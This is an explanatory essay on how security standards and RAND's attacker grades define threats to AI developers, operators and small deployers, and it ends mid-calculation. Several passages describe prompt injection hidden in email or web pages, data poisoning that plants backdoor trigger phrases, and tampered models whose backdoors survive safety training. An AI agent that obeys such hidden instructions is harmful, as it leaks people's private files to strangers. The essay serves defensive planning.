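# Security threat models for AI systems in large and small organisations

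## What is a threat model, and why might it differ between a large and a small organisation?

In computer security, a threat model is a statement of what an organisation wants to protect, from which attackers, what resources and access those attackers have, and which attacks it has decided not to defend against. Every set of security measures is based on a threat model, even if nobody wrote it down. A firm that installs updates promptly and asks its staff for a second code at login has done a lot to stop criminals who try stolen passwords in bulk, but very little to stop a foreign intelligence service that can bribe one of its administrators. That may be reasonable if the firm chose to accept the risk.

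Often nobody at a firm has chosen its threat model, because the firm took its security measures from a standard, a shared list that a government, an industry body or a large customer asks organisations to follow. Artificial intelligence makes this more awkward, because the same standard may now have to serve both a company that trains one of the most capable models in the world and a small office that rents such a model by the month.

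### The parts of a threat model

The thing to protect, called the asset, can be data, money, a service that has to stay up or a record that has to be right. In its security guidance for government services, the UK's Government Security Group gives a worked example of a website that takes grant applications and pays out the grants. The public expects the site to work at any hour, and officials expect the bank details in it to be correct, so an attacker could do real harm without stealing anything. The example marks 14 threat events on a diagram, each at the point where it might hit the service.

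A threat model also describes the possible attackers. A department that follows the Government Security Group's *Sourcing a threat assessment* gets a list of actors who might want to harm it, such as hacktivists, organised criminals or disgruntled employees, each rated from very low to very high. The list also gives each actor's motivation, intent and capability. Capability covers skill, people, time, money, infrastructure and access. The American research organisation RAND (2024) sorts attacking operations into five grades on roughly this basis.

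An attacker's access matters separately from their skill, because an unskilled employee with a valid login can be a bigger threat than a skilled outsider. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes attackers who can send queries to a model, those who control some of its training data, those who can alter documents or web pages that it will read while it works, and those who can change the model itself. A company that publishes its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which let anyone who copies them run it) gives everyone this last kind of access.

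NIST lists an attacker's possible aims as stopping the system from working for other people, making it give wrong results, obtaining private information, and bypassing the owner's restrictions to misuse the model. An attacker with only query access might pursue any of them.

Finally, a threat model should state what it excludes, which is important but easy to overlook. RAND's report covers theft of the weights of frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. It excludes training data, source code, sabotage of the model and misuse through legitimate channels. It also excludes models whose weights are already public, since guarding one copy of a public file achieves nothing. NIST's taxonomy covers attacks that exploit how machine learning works and leaves ordinary break-ins to older guidance. A security team would therefore need other sources for advice on ordinary threats such as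 ransomware on a payroll server.

### Threat models, risk assessments and lists of measures

Security professionals use the term "threat model" loosely. NCC Group, a security consultancy, jokes that asking a room of them what threat modelling is will start an argument, with the compliance officer producing a spreadsheet and the tester who plays the attacker producing a graph of attack paths.

Official definitions also differ on whether threat modelling is part of risk assessment, though this changes little in practice. NIST's *threat modeling* glossary entry calls it "a form of risk assessment", while Government Security Group's *Performing threat modelling* places it before the risk assessment, which uses its results. Under NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a risk combines the harm an event would do with the likelihood that it happens, so an assessor needs to identify threats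 and vulnerabilities and then estimate harm and likelihood. A threat model supplies the attackers and their ways in. It can include a state intelligence service without estimating how likely that service is to attack. The assessor has to guess at that likelihood later.

A list of security measures differs from a threat model because it omits the reasoning behind each measure. In the British procedure, specialists take each threat event, ask which measures would reduce it, and note the costs and drawbacks. In one example, an attacker floods a website with junk traffic to take it offline. The proposed measure is a filter, which the service already pays for as part of its content delivery network and which may occasionally block a legitimate user. Someone who reads only "filter incoming traffic" in a checklist cannot tell how large a flood the writer had in mind or who was expected to send it.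 Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) presented threat modelling in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a draft for NIST, so that organisations would not have to rely on "best practice" lists alone. In January 2025, NIST was still planning to finish the draft.

Threat modelling takes time and knowledge to do properly, which is one reason an organisation's size matters. Government Security Group calls it highly technical work for specialists, who should repeat it when the design changes in ways that affect security or when new threats appear. But the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners, says everyone can and should do it, by asking what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it and whether they did a good enough job. A reviewer on the Shostack + Friends Blog wondered whether NIST was setting the bar too high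 with a sample threat model that had 13 authors and 50 pages of content.

Any office manager can ask the manifesto's questions, but a small firm will have trouble answering "what can go wrong", because a good answer depends on knowing who attacks whom and how, which costs money to find out. So a small firm tends to borrow its threat model from whoever wrote the standard it follows or sold it the software. A large company can check a borrowed threat model against its own threat intelligence and correct it.

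### Attacks particular to AI systems

An attacker who steals a copy of a model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, can run the model without the developer's monitoring and restrictions. The attacker also avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

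An attacker can also copy a model by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This technique is called distillation, and developers routinely and legitimately use it on their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of running over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Fortune (2026) reported this as an allegation, and the attribution rests on Anthropic's own account of its records and of what industry partners saw.

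Prompt injection targets a model that is already in use. The attacker hides instructions in text that the AI system will read, such as an email or a web page, and the system then follows them. This works because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. The attack can do more harm when the system is an agent, meaning a model that can take actions such as sending mail or running code.

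Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker plants or alters some of the training data, for instance by buying a web domain on a published list of training sources and replacing its content. This can create a backdoor, a word or phrase that switches off the model's restrictions for anyone who knows to type it.

A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software, models, data or services they rely on. With AI, this includes a ready-made model that somebody tampered with before offering it for download. NIST cites research in which backdoors in such models survived further training by the customer, and even additional safety training.

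### Frontier developers, platform operators and deployers

How an organisation can deal with these attacks depends on its role in the AI supply chain. A frontier developer trains the most capable models. A platform operator hosts models or AI services that many other organisations use. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or product without having trained the underlying model. NIST observes that in generative AI, different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build applications on it.

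A single organisation can also hold several roles. Anthropic is both a developer and a platform operator because it trains Claude and sells access to it through its own interface and other companies' clouds. Any such company also becomes a deployer once its own staff use the model for work.

A weakness in a widely used model can affect every application built on it, and a deployer who discovers it usually cannot fix it. Deployers also create risks that the developer never sees. If a law firm connects a model to its case files, the developer does not know which files those are or who else can write to them.

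### Two ways to get the attacker wrong

An organisation that assumes too weak an attacker leaves gaps in its defences that attackers will look for. Adversaries who notice a safeguard may wait, add resources, change their method or pick a less protected victim, which NIST calls threat shifting. Anthropic describes a modest example in the distillation campaigns, where a new account replaced each one the company banned. A measure that stops only a persistent attacker's first attempt may give very little protection.

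A gap in an organisation's threat model can also harm people outside it. RAND worries that one security team's idiosyncratic view at a frontier developer could have consequences far outside the company. RAND also notes that discussions of commercial companies often omit high-priority state operations altogether. An executive who considers only the company's own losses could omit them in good faith.

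Defending against an unrealistically strong attacker is expensive, especially for an organisation with little money. If a firm spends so much on a shielded server room that it cannot pay someone to install updates, it becomes more vulnerable to nearly all attackers. People may also ignore a standard they find absurdly demanding, or fill in the forms without changing how they work.

That last effect is plausible, though the support for it is mostly expert judgement. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that standards should use attacker profiles suited to a system's value and exposure, and offer ways to comply that allow for what different organisations can manage. They chose their priorities through interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts. This is a reasonable way to learn what experts worry about, but it gives poor evidence of how many firms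 abandon a standard because it is too demanding. Some of the team also work for a company that sells security assessments, as they disclose.

Size is relevant to both errors, but only as a rough guide. Large companies tend to have more worth stealing, more people relying on them and more money to spend. These do not always go together, however, and a small supplier may have access to the systems of many large customers.

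### Three example organisations

The organisations that follow are invented, and so are their figures.

Organisation A is a frontier developer with 4,000 staff. It hosts its models for others and uses them in its own offices, so it fills all three roles. It holds the weights of its released models and of one it has not yet released, along with its training methods and the prompts and files that customers send in. About 200,000 businesses have built products or daily routines on its service. If the models can do dangerous things in the wrong hands, people who have never heard of A also have a stake in its weights. Organisation A employs 250 security staff, spends $200 million a year on security, and can build a tool when nobody sells the one it needs.

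Organisation B is a software company of 200 people. It took an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download and run) and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on clinical notes. It sells the result to 60 hospitals as a program that drafts discharge letters. B is a deployer, but because it runs the program for the hospitals on rented cloud servers, it looks to them rather like a small platform. The original weights are public, so B doesn't need to guard them. The fine-tuned weights are B's own and may contain traces of the notes. B also holds the live patient records that pass through its servers and the credentials that connect it to each hospital. Doctors sign the letters the program writes, and a fault in the model would reach all 60 hospitals with the next update. B has two security engineers and a security budget of about $500,000 a year, including salaries.

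Organisation C is an accountancy firm with 12 people and 400 clients, most of them shops, tradespeople and families. It pays a monthly fee for a hosted AI agent that reads incoming mail, opens client files and drafts replies, some of which it sends without anyone checking. The files contain tax returns, payroll and bank details, and the clients rely on C to file on time and to send money to the right account. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can send text to the agent. C has no security staff, but one partner deals with an outside technician who comes in for a few hours a month. C spends about $6,000 a year on security in total. It can choose its supplier and decide which folders the agent may open, but it cannot change the model.

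## What kind of attacker do existing security standards assume?

A small firm such as Organisation C, the invented accountancy practice, takes its threat model from the standard it follows. Readers often have to work out how strong an attacker the standard assumes by looking at a footnote, a scoring table or the measures themselves.

A few standards describe the attacker and let each organisation choose a grade. Others grade the harm a breach would do, or match security measures to what an organisation can manage, so the reader has to infer which attacker they assume. The new standards for AI mostly name kinds of attack without specifying the attacker's strength.

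### Grading the attacker

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, pipelines and power stations. It defines its security levels by the attacker each one should keep out. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* summarises them. Level 0 requires nothing, and level 1 covers casual or coincidental violations, such as an operator who wanders into the wrong menu. Level 2 is for deliberate attackers with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation. A level 3 attacker has sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and skills specific to industrial systems. Level 4 raises the resources and the motivation again. (RAND also abbreviates its grades of defence for AI developers to SL, but the two scales have different definitions.)

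IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2013) sets out the technical requirements for each level. Under IEC's procedure, the owner divides the plant into zones, groups of assets sorted by risk, and sets a target level for each zone after assessing the threats to it. A factory could protect its safety controllers against a hostile state and its visitor network against bored employees.

The definitions don't name actual attackers, so manufacturers supply their own examples, which differ. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard* puts cybercrime, which it attributes to an isolated individual, at level 2, and hacktivists and terrorists at level 3. PLCnext, a documentation site for another manufacturer's controllers, puts experts and companies that attack for profit at level 3. An organised ransomware gang could therefore be level 2 by Schneider Electric's examples and level 3 by PLCnext's.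 Both manufacturers put governments at level 4.

The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends level 2 as the minimum. The institute created a certification programme for products under the standard, so it has some interest in purchasers setting strict requirements. But its argument follows from the standard's definitions, under which an owner who settles for level 1 has decided not to defend against deliberate attacks.

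The Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products such as smart cards and firewalls, put numbers on the attacker. An evaluator who finds a possible attack on a product scores it on five factors:

- the time the attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- how much the attacker has to know about the product's design
- how much access to the product the attacker needs
- the equipment

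Suppose an evaluator works out how to read the secret key from a device that encrypts files. The attack takes three weeks, which earns 4 points, and needs an expert, which earns 6. The expert can work from public documents, for 0 points, but has to keep the device on a bench the whole time, for 4 points, and use specialised laboratory equipment, for another 4. The sum is

4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 18.

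Under the scheme's evaluation method, an attack that scores 0 to 9 points requires basic attack potential, 10 to 13 enhanced-basic, 14 to 19 moderate, 20 to 24 high, and 25 or more beyond high. This attack scores 18, so a moderate attacker can break the device, and the maker can claim resistance only to enhanced-basic attackers. If the expert also needed design documents that the maker restricts to a few of its teams, the score would rise by 7 to 25, and this attack would no longer stop the maker from claiming resistance to high attack potential. If somebody instead published a program that let anyone with a laptop carry out the attack in an afternoon, the score would fall to about 1.

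The points measure the resources an attack requires, so they don't distinguish a state laboratory from a rich criminal. They also apply to a product in a described setting. The description commonly assumes that administrators are trustworthy, which means the points don't account for bribing one.

Australia's Essential Eight takes a looser approach and applies it to ordinary office networks. Its eight measures include prompt updates, backups and multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password). The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency that publishes it, defines maturity levels by the attacker's methods and how much they care about getting a particular victim. In the 2023 edition, level one covers attackers who use widely available tools and will take any victim they can find. Level two attackers put more time into a target and have better tools. Level three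 attackers adapt to the victim and depend much less on public tools.

The Directorate bases its measures on these descriptions of attackers. A level two attacker may trick an employee into typing a login code on a fake website, so the Directorate requires a login method that a fake website can't capture. Readers who know about this kind of attack can see the reason for the extra expense.

The Directorate also warns that even level three will not stop an attacker who is willing and able to spend enough time, money and effort. It tells organisations to focus more on attackers' methods and targeting than on named groups, since the same group may use basic methods on one victim and advanced methods on another. However, its suggestions for who should choose which level are based partly on size, with level one for small and medium firms, level two for large ones, and level three for critical infrastructure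 and others in high-threat environments.

### Grading the harm

US federal agencies choose security measures, called controls, from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, sorts part of the catalogue into low, moderate and high baselines. Federal agencies must start from these baselines for most of their systems, and private organisations may do so. The names refer to how much harm would follow if the information in a system leaked, if somebody altered it, or if the system stopped working. An agency rates each of these three harms, and the highest rating decides the baseline, a rule NIST calls the high water mark.

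For example, Organisation B might rate a leak of patient records from its discharge letter program as moderate and a day's outage as low, because doctors can write letters by hand. But an altered dose in a letter could kill someone, so B would rate alteration as high, and the whole system would need the high baseline. B can rate these harms and choose the baseline without considering who might want to alter a letter.

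In its list of assumptions, NIST includes insider threats and "advanced persistent threats" within an organisation among the circumstances that its baselines, even the "high" one, do not address. An advanced persistent threat is NIST's term for an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources. The law-firm alert *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* explains that the term generally refers to groups associated with states such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

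The exclusion applies to all three baselines, including high. The baselines must stop some of what such groups do, since spies also exploit stolen passwords and outdated software, but NIST doesn't claim that the baselines are enough. An organisation that expects an APT will probably need more controls from the catalogue. It should add them through what NIST calls tailoring, in which an organisation adds, removes or adjusts controls and documents its reasons. The organisation considers the attacker at this stage, provided it has someone able to do so.

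NIST also assumes that organisations have the structure, resources and infrastructure to implement the controls. In a footnote, it concedes that small businesses, municipalities and first responders may not have these. So the baselines as written fit neither Organisation A nor Organisation C. A would have to add measures against attackers whom NIST left out, and C doesn't have the staff to implement the baselines.

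NIST publishes its requirements against APTs separately, as SP 800-172. The third revision, released in May 2026, replaces a version from February 2021. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026) sets requirements for organisations outside the federal government that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. In it, NIST explicitly identifies the attacker as an APT. According to the law firm's alert, NIST credits this attacker with the expertise and resources to combine computer intrusion with physical and deceptive methods.

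The scope of SP 800-172 is narrow, though. In the final public draft of its revision, NIST limited the requirements to information associated with a critical programme or a high value asset, and intended agencies to impose them through contracts. Agencies also choose which requirements to impose, and Pillitteri and Ross do not expect any agency to select them all. The weights of a commercial AI model would not normally count as government information. Organisation A could therefore own weights that several foreign intelligence services want without any contract requiring it to follow SP 800-172, though it could adopt the requirements voluntarily.

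### Fitting the measures to the organisation

The CIS Controls, from the American non-profit Center for Internet Security, start from how much security expertise an organisation has. Version 8.1, from 2024, contains 153 safeguards in three implementation groups. The first group has 56 safeguards for small and medium organisations that have little security expertise and worry mainly about staying in business. The second adds 74 for organisations that employ people to manage security and often hold sensitive client information. The third adds the remaining 23, for organisations with specialists in different branches of security.

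Each group of safeguards is meant for a particular kind of attacker. The center chose the first 56 safeguards to stop general, untargeted attacks, and it expects the full set to reduce targeted attacks by sophisticated adversaries. An organisation that picks its group by staff and budget is therefore also picking which attacker to defend against, perhaps without noticing. Organisation C would take the first group. Organisation B, with two security engineers and the records of 60 hospitals, would probably take the second. The grouping also depends on how sensitive the data is, so B can't justify taking the first group by its size alone.

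It makes sense to start from what a firm can manage, because a safeguard it can't run doesn't protect it. But the size of a firm's staff doesn't show whether its actual attackers are as weak as this method assumes.

Cyber Essentials, the British government's certification scheme, aims to stop the most common attacks from the internet, which need little skill and rely on tools that anybody can get. It does not distinguish between grades of attacker. Its five groups of controls are firewalls, secure settings, security updates, control of user accounts, and protection against malware, and they apply to firms of every size. Firms have 14 days to install an update that fixes a serious flaw, which makes sense against attackers who scan the internet for machines that missed last month's updates.

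Cyber Essentials Plus is meant to stop the same kind of attacker as the basic Cyber Essentials certificate. It has the same five groups of controls, but an assessor tests the systems instead of relying on the firm's answers, so the buyer can be more confident that the controls work.

For Organisation C this is a clear and affordable starting point, and it protects the firm's AI agent as it does any other account. It helps less against prompt injection, because the agent would follow a hidden instruction while using a valid login on an updated machine. The agent could therefore send a client's tax return to a stranger even if C had all five groups of controls in place.

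### ETSI's baseline for AI systems

EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), is the most finished of the standards written for AI. Published as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), it contains thirteen principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI first issued the requirements as a technical specification in April 2025, then as a full European Standard in December. It gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any that conflict with it. *A world first* (2026), an article in ETSI's own magazine, calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements for everyone in the AI supply chain across the whole life cycle.

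ETSI requires developers and system operators to analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks, and to do so again when they add or change a setting. It recommends that their threat modelling include regular reviews and cover attacks particular to AI. ETSI names data poisoning, model inversion, which infers sensitive information about the training data from the model's answers, and membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in that data.

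ETSI doesn't specify the attacker's skill, budget or motive, which makes some of its requirements hard to interpret. It requires developers and operators to make AI systems that "withstand adversarial AI attacks". ETSI defines these attacks as any attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which could range from a teenager's trick to a year of work by a government laboratory. No developer can promise to withstand all of them, and ETSI accepts elsewhere that a raised level of risk will remain whatever controls an organisation applies. Where weights could be confidential, developers must give them "proportionate protections", but ETSI doesn't say what the protections should be proportionate to.

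In practice, the organisation's own attitude to risk will fill the gap. Under another provision, system operators choose their controls based on a range of considerations, including cost, in line with their "corporate risk tolerance". An organisation could accept the risk of a state stealing its model weights, protect them only against ordinary criminals, and still argue that it complies as well as a competitor that spends ten times as much.

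ETSI had some reason not to specify an attacker. The same provisions have to work for a company that trains large models and for a shop with a chatbot, and no single attacker would suit both. An organisation that models its own threats can also use facts about its system that no standards committee has. But even a large company with a security team has an incentive to conclude that it faces only the attackers it can afford to stop. An optional scale of attackers, like the one in IEC 62443, would have kept the flexibility while making each organisation state which attacker it assumed.

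ETSI does not exempt small firms. Its definitions of developer and system operator cover any type of business, and it excludes only academics who build AI systems purely for research and won't deploy them. Organisation B is a developer because it adapted a model, and a system operator because it deploys the result for hospitals under contract. It has the same duty as Organisation A to apply "proportionate protections" to its weights.

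Organisation C is harder to place because the definitions don't settle whether it is a system operator or an end-user. If connecting a rented agent to the firm's mail and files counts as deploying an AI system, C is a system operator. It then has to keep an inventory of its assets, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, test the system before using it, log what the system and its users do, and maintain incident and recovery plans for it. If the supplier is the operator, C's staff are end-users, and almost the only security requirement addressed to them is to protect sensitive data. That is a large difference for a firm of twelve people. C probably also counts as a data custodian, since it controls who may see its clients' files.

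One provision would help C under either reading. When developers can't resolve a threat, they have to tell system operators, so that operators can add it to their own threat models, and operators have to pass this on to end-users. If the developer of C's agent knows that hidden instructions in email sometimes work, the developer or the operator should tell C.

ETSI also promised a practical guide for small and medium firms and other users. *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) appeared in May 2025, when the requirements were still a technical specification, and follows that version's wording. It explains each provision through four kinds of project: a chatbot built on a rented model, a fraud detector trained by a mid-size company, a large commercial model, and an open model from a small organisation. Organisations may meet a provision in ways other than those in the examples.

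The guide reduces the paperwork for small organisations but not the threat analysis. The small organisation with an open model should do the same type of threat modelling as the provider of a large commercial one. It can skip the formal governance approval, which ETSI calls "not applicable to small organizations", and work from reusable templates in free diagram software. It can also send its suppliers a simple self-assessment checklist, whereas larger companies would ask for fuller assurances.

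A firm like C gets less from these allowances than the guide's purpose suggests, because they appear under the project in which a small organisation develops or adapts an open model. C is closer to the small retailer with a shopping chatbot. The guide gives that retailer the same advice as large enterprises, hospitals and local councils, including a governance policy that requires a formal review of the threat model before each major deployment. A small shop would be right to ignore that requirement, but its owner wouldn't know this from a literal reading of the guide.

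The guide describes how to rank risks by likelihood and consequence. It rates prompt injection through outside text as high for a recruitment chatbot and low for one that summarises internal documents. The difference is easy to justify, because strangers write job applications. But it reflects only the attacker's access, so the guide, like the standard, doesn't specify the attacker's ability. For lists of attacks, it refers readers to public catalogues, including NIST's taxonomy.

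In January 2026, after the requirements had been published, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described a companion document on conformity assessment as still in development. Assessors will struggle to judge whether protections are proportionate until someone specifies which attacker to judge them against.

### NIST's drafts for AI

NIST has two AI security projects in progress, and neither has produced a final document. Both changed their names in 2026, after an executive order of 29 September directed federal departments to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

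*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes, to AI. NIST published the preliminary draft, IR 8596, on 16 December 2025. It has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. NIST took comments until 30 January 2026 and held three online working sessions in April and May. Staff are now reviewing the comments, according to the project's current page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*.

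The part on thwarting attacks concerns every organisation, including one that uses no AI, because its attackers may use AI. However, this focus area describes attackers by the tool they use and leaves out how capable they are, even though a student and an intelligence service can both rent a language model.

The other project adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue. Its page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, gives the new short name as COSIS. Until 20 October 2026 the project was called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, or COSAiS. An overlay is a list of additions and changes that fits an existing catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST proposes overlays for five uses:

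- assistants built on language models
- predictive models, which forecast or classify
- single agents
- groups of agents
- the work of AI developers

So far NIST has published a concept paper, in August 2025, and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models, in January 2026. NIST (2026) planned to release the first full drafts by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026, but the project's page listed none in October. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. The volume for developers comes after those for predictive and generative AI, and the volume for agents comes last, so Organisation C will wait longest for advice on the kind of system it uses.

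According to the outline, staff build an overlay by matching the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to controls in the catalogue. They set aside the controls that an organisation should already have and adjust the rest for AI. Each entry lists the codes of the specific attacks it addresses, so an engineer can tell what the control is for. For instance, a control on preventing data from leaving a system gets new guidance about people who extract training data by questioning a model. Another control requires developers to model threats and analyse vulnerabilities, a step the moderate baseline doesn't require. Like ETSI, the overlay doesn't grade the people behind the attacks.

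A bigger difficulty is that the overlays build on a baseline that does not address insider threats or APTs, which may be the attackers who matter most for a frontier developer. NIST assumes that the organisation has rated its AI system as moderate and has already implemented the moderate baseline of SP 800-53B. An overlay will therefore lack measures against these attackers unless NIST adds them. The candidate list for predictive AI includes penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack the system, and the use of intelligence from all sources in risk assessment. Either could help against a strong attacker, but both are proposals for one overlay, and NIST has yet to publish a draft for developers.

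The assumption fits small firms equally poorly, because it also assumes an existing cybersecurity programme and a process for managing risk, whereas Organisation C has only a partner and a visiting technician. NIST has asked reviewers for alternatives and says it will reconsider the assumption, so the final version may resolve both problems.

### The standards side by side

| Standard | How it expresses the attacker | Strongest attacker covered | Intended users |
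|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | States means, resources, skills and motivation in levels | A state with extended resources at level 4, as manufacturers read it | Owners and suppliers of industrial control systems |
| Common Criteria | States attack potential in points | High attack potential, up to 24 points | Makers and buyers of security products |
| Essential Eight (Australia) | States methods and targeting in maturity levels | An adaptive attacker who relies little on public tools, short of one who will spend whatever it takes | Organisations with ordinary office networks |
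| SP 800-53B, from NIST | Grades harm and leaves the attacker implied | Unstated; the baselines do not address APTs or insiders | US federal agencies; others by choice |
| SP 800-172 Revision 3, from Pillitteri and Ross | States the attacker as an APT | Groups with state resources | Holders of sensitive government information, where a contract requires it |
| CIS Controls | Implies the attacker through the organisation's means and data | A sophisticated attacker with a chosen target, in the third group | Organisations of any size |
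| Cyber Essentials (UK) | Sets one floor against common attacks | A low-skilled attacker with widely available tools | Organisations of any size |
| EN 304 223, from ETSI | Names kinds of attack; capability absent | Unstated; each organisation decides | Developers, operators and data custodians of AI systems |
| IR 8596, from Megas and colleagues (draft) | Names AI as an attacker's tool; no grades in the focus areas | Unstated in the focus areas | Organisations at any stage of using AI, including those that use none |
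| COSIS overlays, from NIST (concept paper and outline only) | Names kinds of attack; capability absent | Unstated; the outline builds on the moderate baseline | Users and developers of AI systems that already have a security programme |

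## How strong an attacker should the largest AI developers plan for?

Organisation A, the invented frontier developer, could comply with ETSI's standard for AI systems without deciding whether it intends to stop a foreign intelligence service. RAND designed its 2024 scale to give companies and policymakers common terms for discussing that decision. It grades attacking operations from OC1 to OC5 (operational capacity) and defences from SL1 to SL5 (security level). Each security level should stop operations with the same number.

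RAND leaves the choice of level to others. A company that holds a frontier model's weights has fairly good reasons to plan for OC4, the ordinary operations of capable states. OC5 is a harder case, because in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build a defence against it, and its experts disagreed about whether one would work.

### The five grades

A later RAND report, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprints the 2024 definitions in full. The table condenses them.

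| Grade of attack | People and skill | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with | Matching defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own attack infrastructure, but no access | SL2 |
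| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider already has access | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications | SL4 |
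| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

A grade describes a single operation, so the same attacker can run operations of different grades. A capable hacker group's operation is OC2 when the group attacks whatever victim it can find, and OC3 when it devotes months to one company. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but it reserves OC5 for the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states.

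The figures are rough ceilings, and the gaps between them are large. An operation with a $50 million budget would count as OC5 because it has five times the money of the largest OC4 operation, even though it has only a twentieth of the OC5 maximum. A company with SL4 defences could not assume they would stop such an operation.

RAND is cautious in its claims about the defences. It says a system at SL4 can "likely" thwart most standard operations by leading institutions. For SL5, it says only that one could plausibly claim the system would thwart most top-priority operations.

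At SL1, a company uses multi-factor login, gives staff only the access their jobs need, and installs updates moderately often. SL2 mostly means applying the same good practices everywhere. The company also keeps its weights on servers, not laptops, and pays outsiders to test its security. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

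At SL3, a company starts to defend against its own staff. It cuts the number of people who can reach the weights and requires them to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. SL4 also isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. At this level, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. SL5 puts the weights on a completely isolated network and bans unsupervised visits to the machines that hold them.

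RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped 80% of the attempts that reached it, two layers would let through 4% of attempts and four would let through 0.16%. But these figures hold only if getting through one layer doesn't help an attacker get through the next. If one administrator holds the passwords to three layers, the three together may protect no better than one.

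### How RAND chose the measures

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six national security officials, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations, and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND used these interviews and published material to compile a list of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. They range from exploiting unpatched software to bribery, blackmail and a military takeover of the building. RAND included a vector if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

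The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They imagined a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. The score also had to reflect whether an attacker would be willing to take the risk.

RAND used the scores to assign each measure to a security level. Suppose a vector scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Measures against it would first appear at SL4, because OC4 is the lowest grade with a score above 1. Eight of the 38 vectors followed this general pattern, so a company planning only for criminals and insiders could overlook all eight.

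The scores describe attacks on a company with SL1 defences, so they don't measure how likely an OC4 operation is to beat SL4. RAND judged that separately, by showing drafts of the levels to experts and revising them. It calls the levels rough benchmarks, not a complete standard or a compliance scheme.

The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They gave similar answers about ordinary hacking but very different ones about spying, physical break-ins and supply-chain attacks. They were particularly divided over side-channel attacks, which read secrets from things like a machine's electromagnetic emissions, and over access to large stocks of zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the software's maker. Most agreed that nobody could be very sure about attacks particular to AI.

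Their views on the defences followed the same pattern. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but argued about details of SL3. They disagreed more about the higher levels, where some thought SL3 would already stop every attacker and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

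So a developer can treat SL1 and SL2 as settled practice, but should treat the lists for SL4 and SL5 as informed proposals. The disagreement is a poor reason to ignore strong attackers, though. RAND thinks its scores may be too low, because the public learns of only some state operations, and many of those years later. Estimates based on the price of an attack can also make the threat look smaller than it is. If a state has already spent $500,000 to find or buy an unknown flaw in a web browser, it can use the flaw again for very little. An analyst who counts the full price against each target might wrongly conclude that few attackers would use the flaw on one company.

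### Why a small chance per attempt can still lead to a breach

RAND's scores are for one operation, and it notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If each operation has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all n operations fail is (1 - p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^n.

Suppose a developer's defences stop 98% of operations, so that p = 0.02, and it faces 100 of them. The result is

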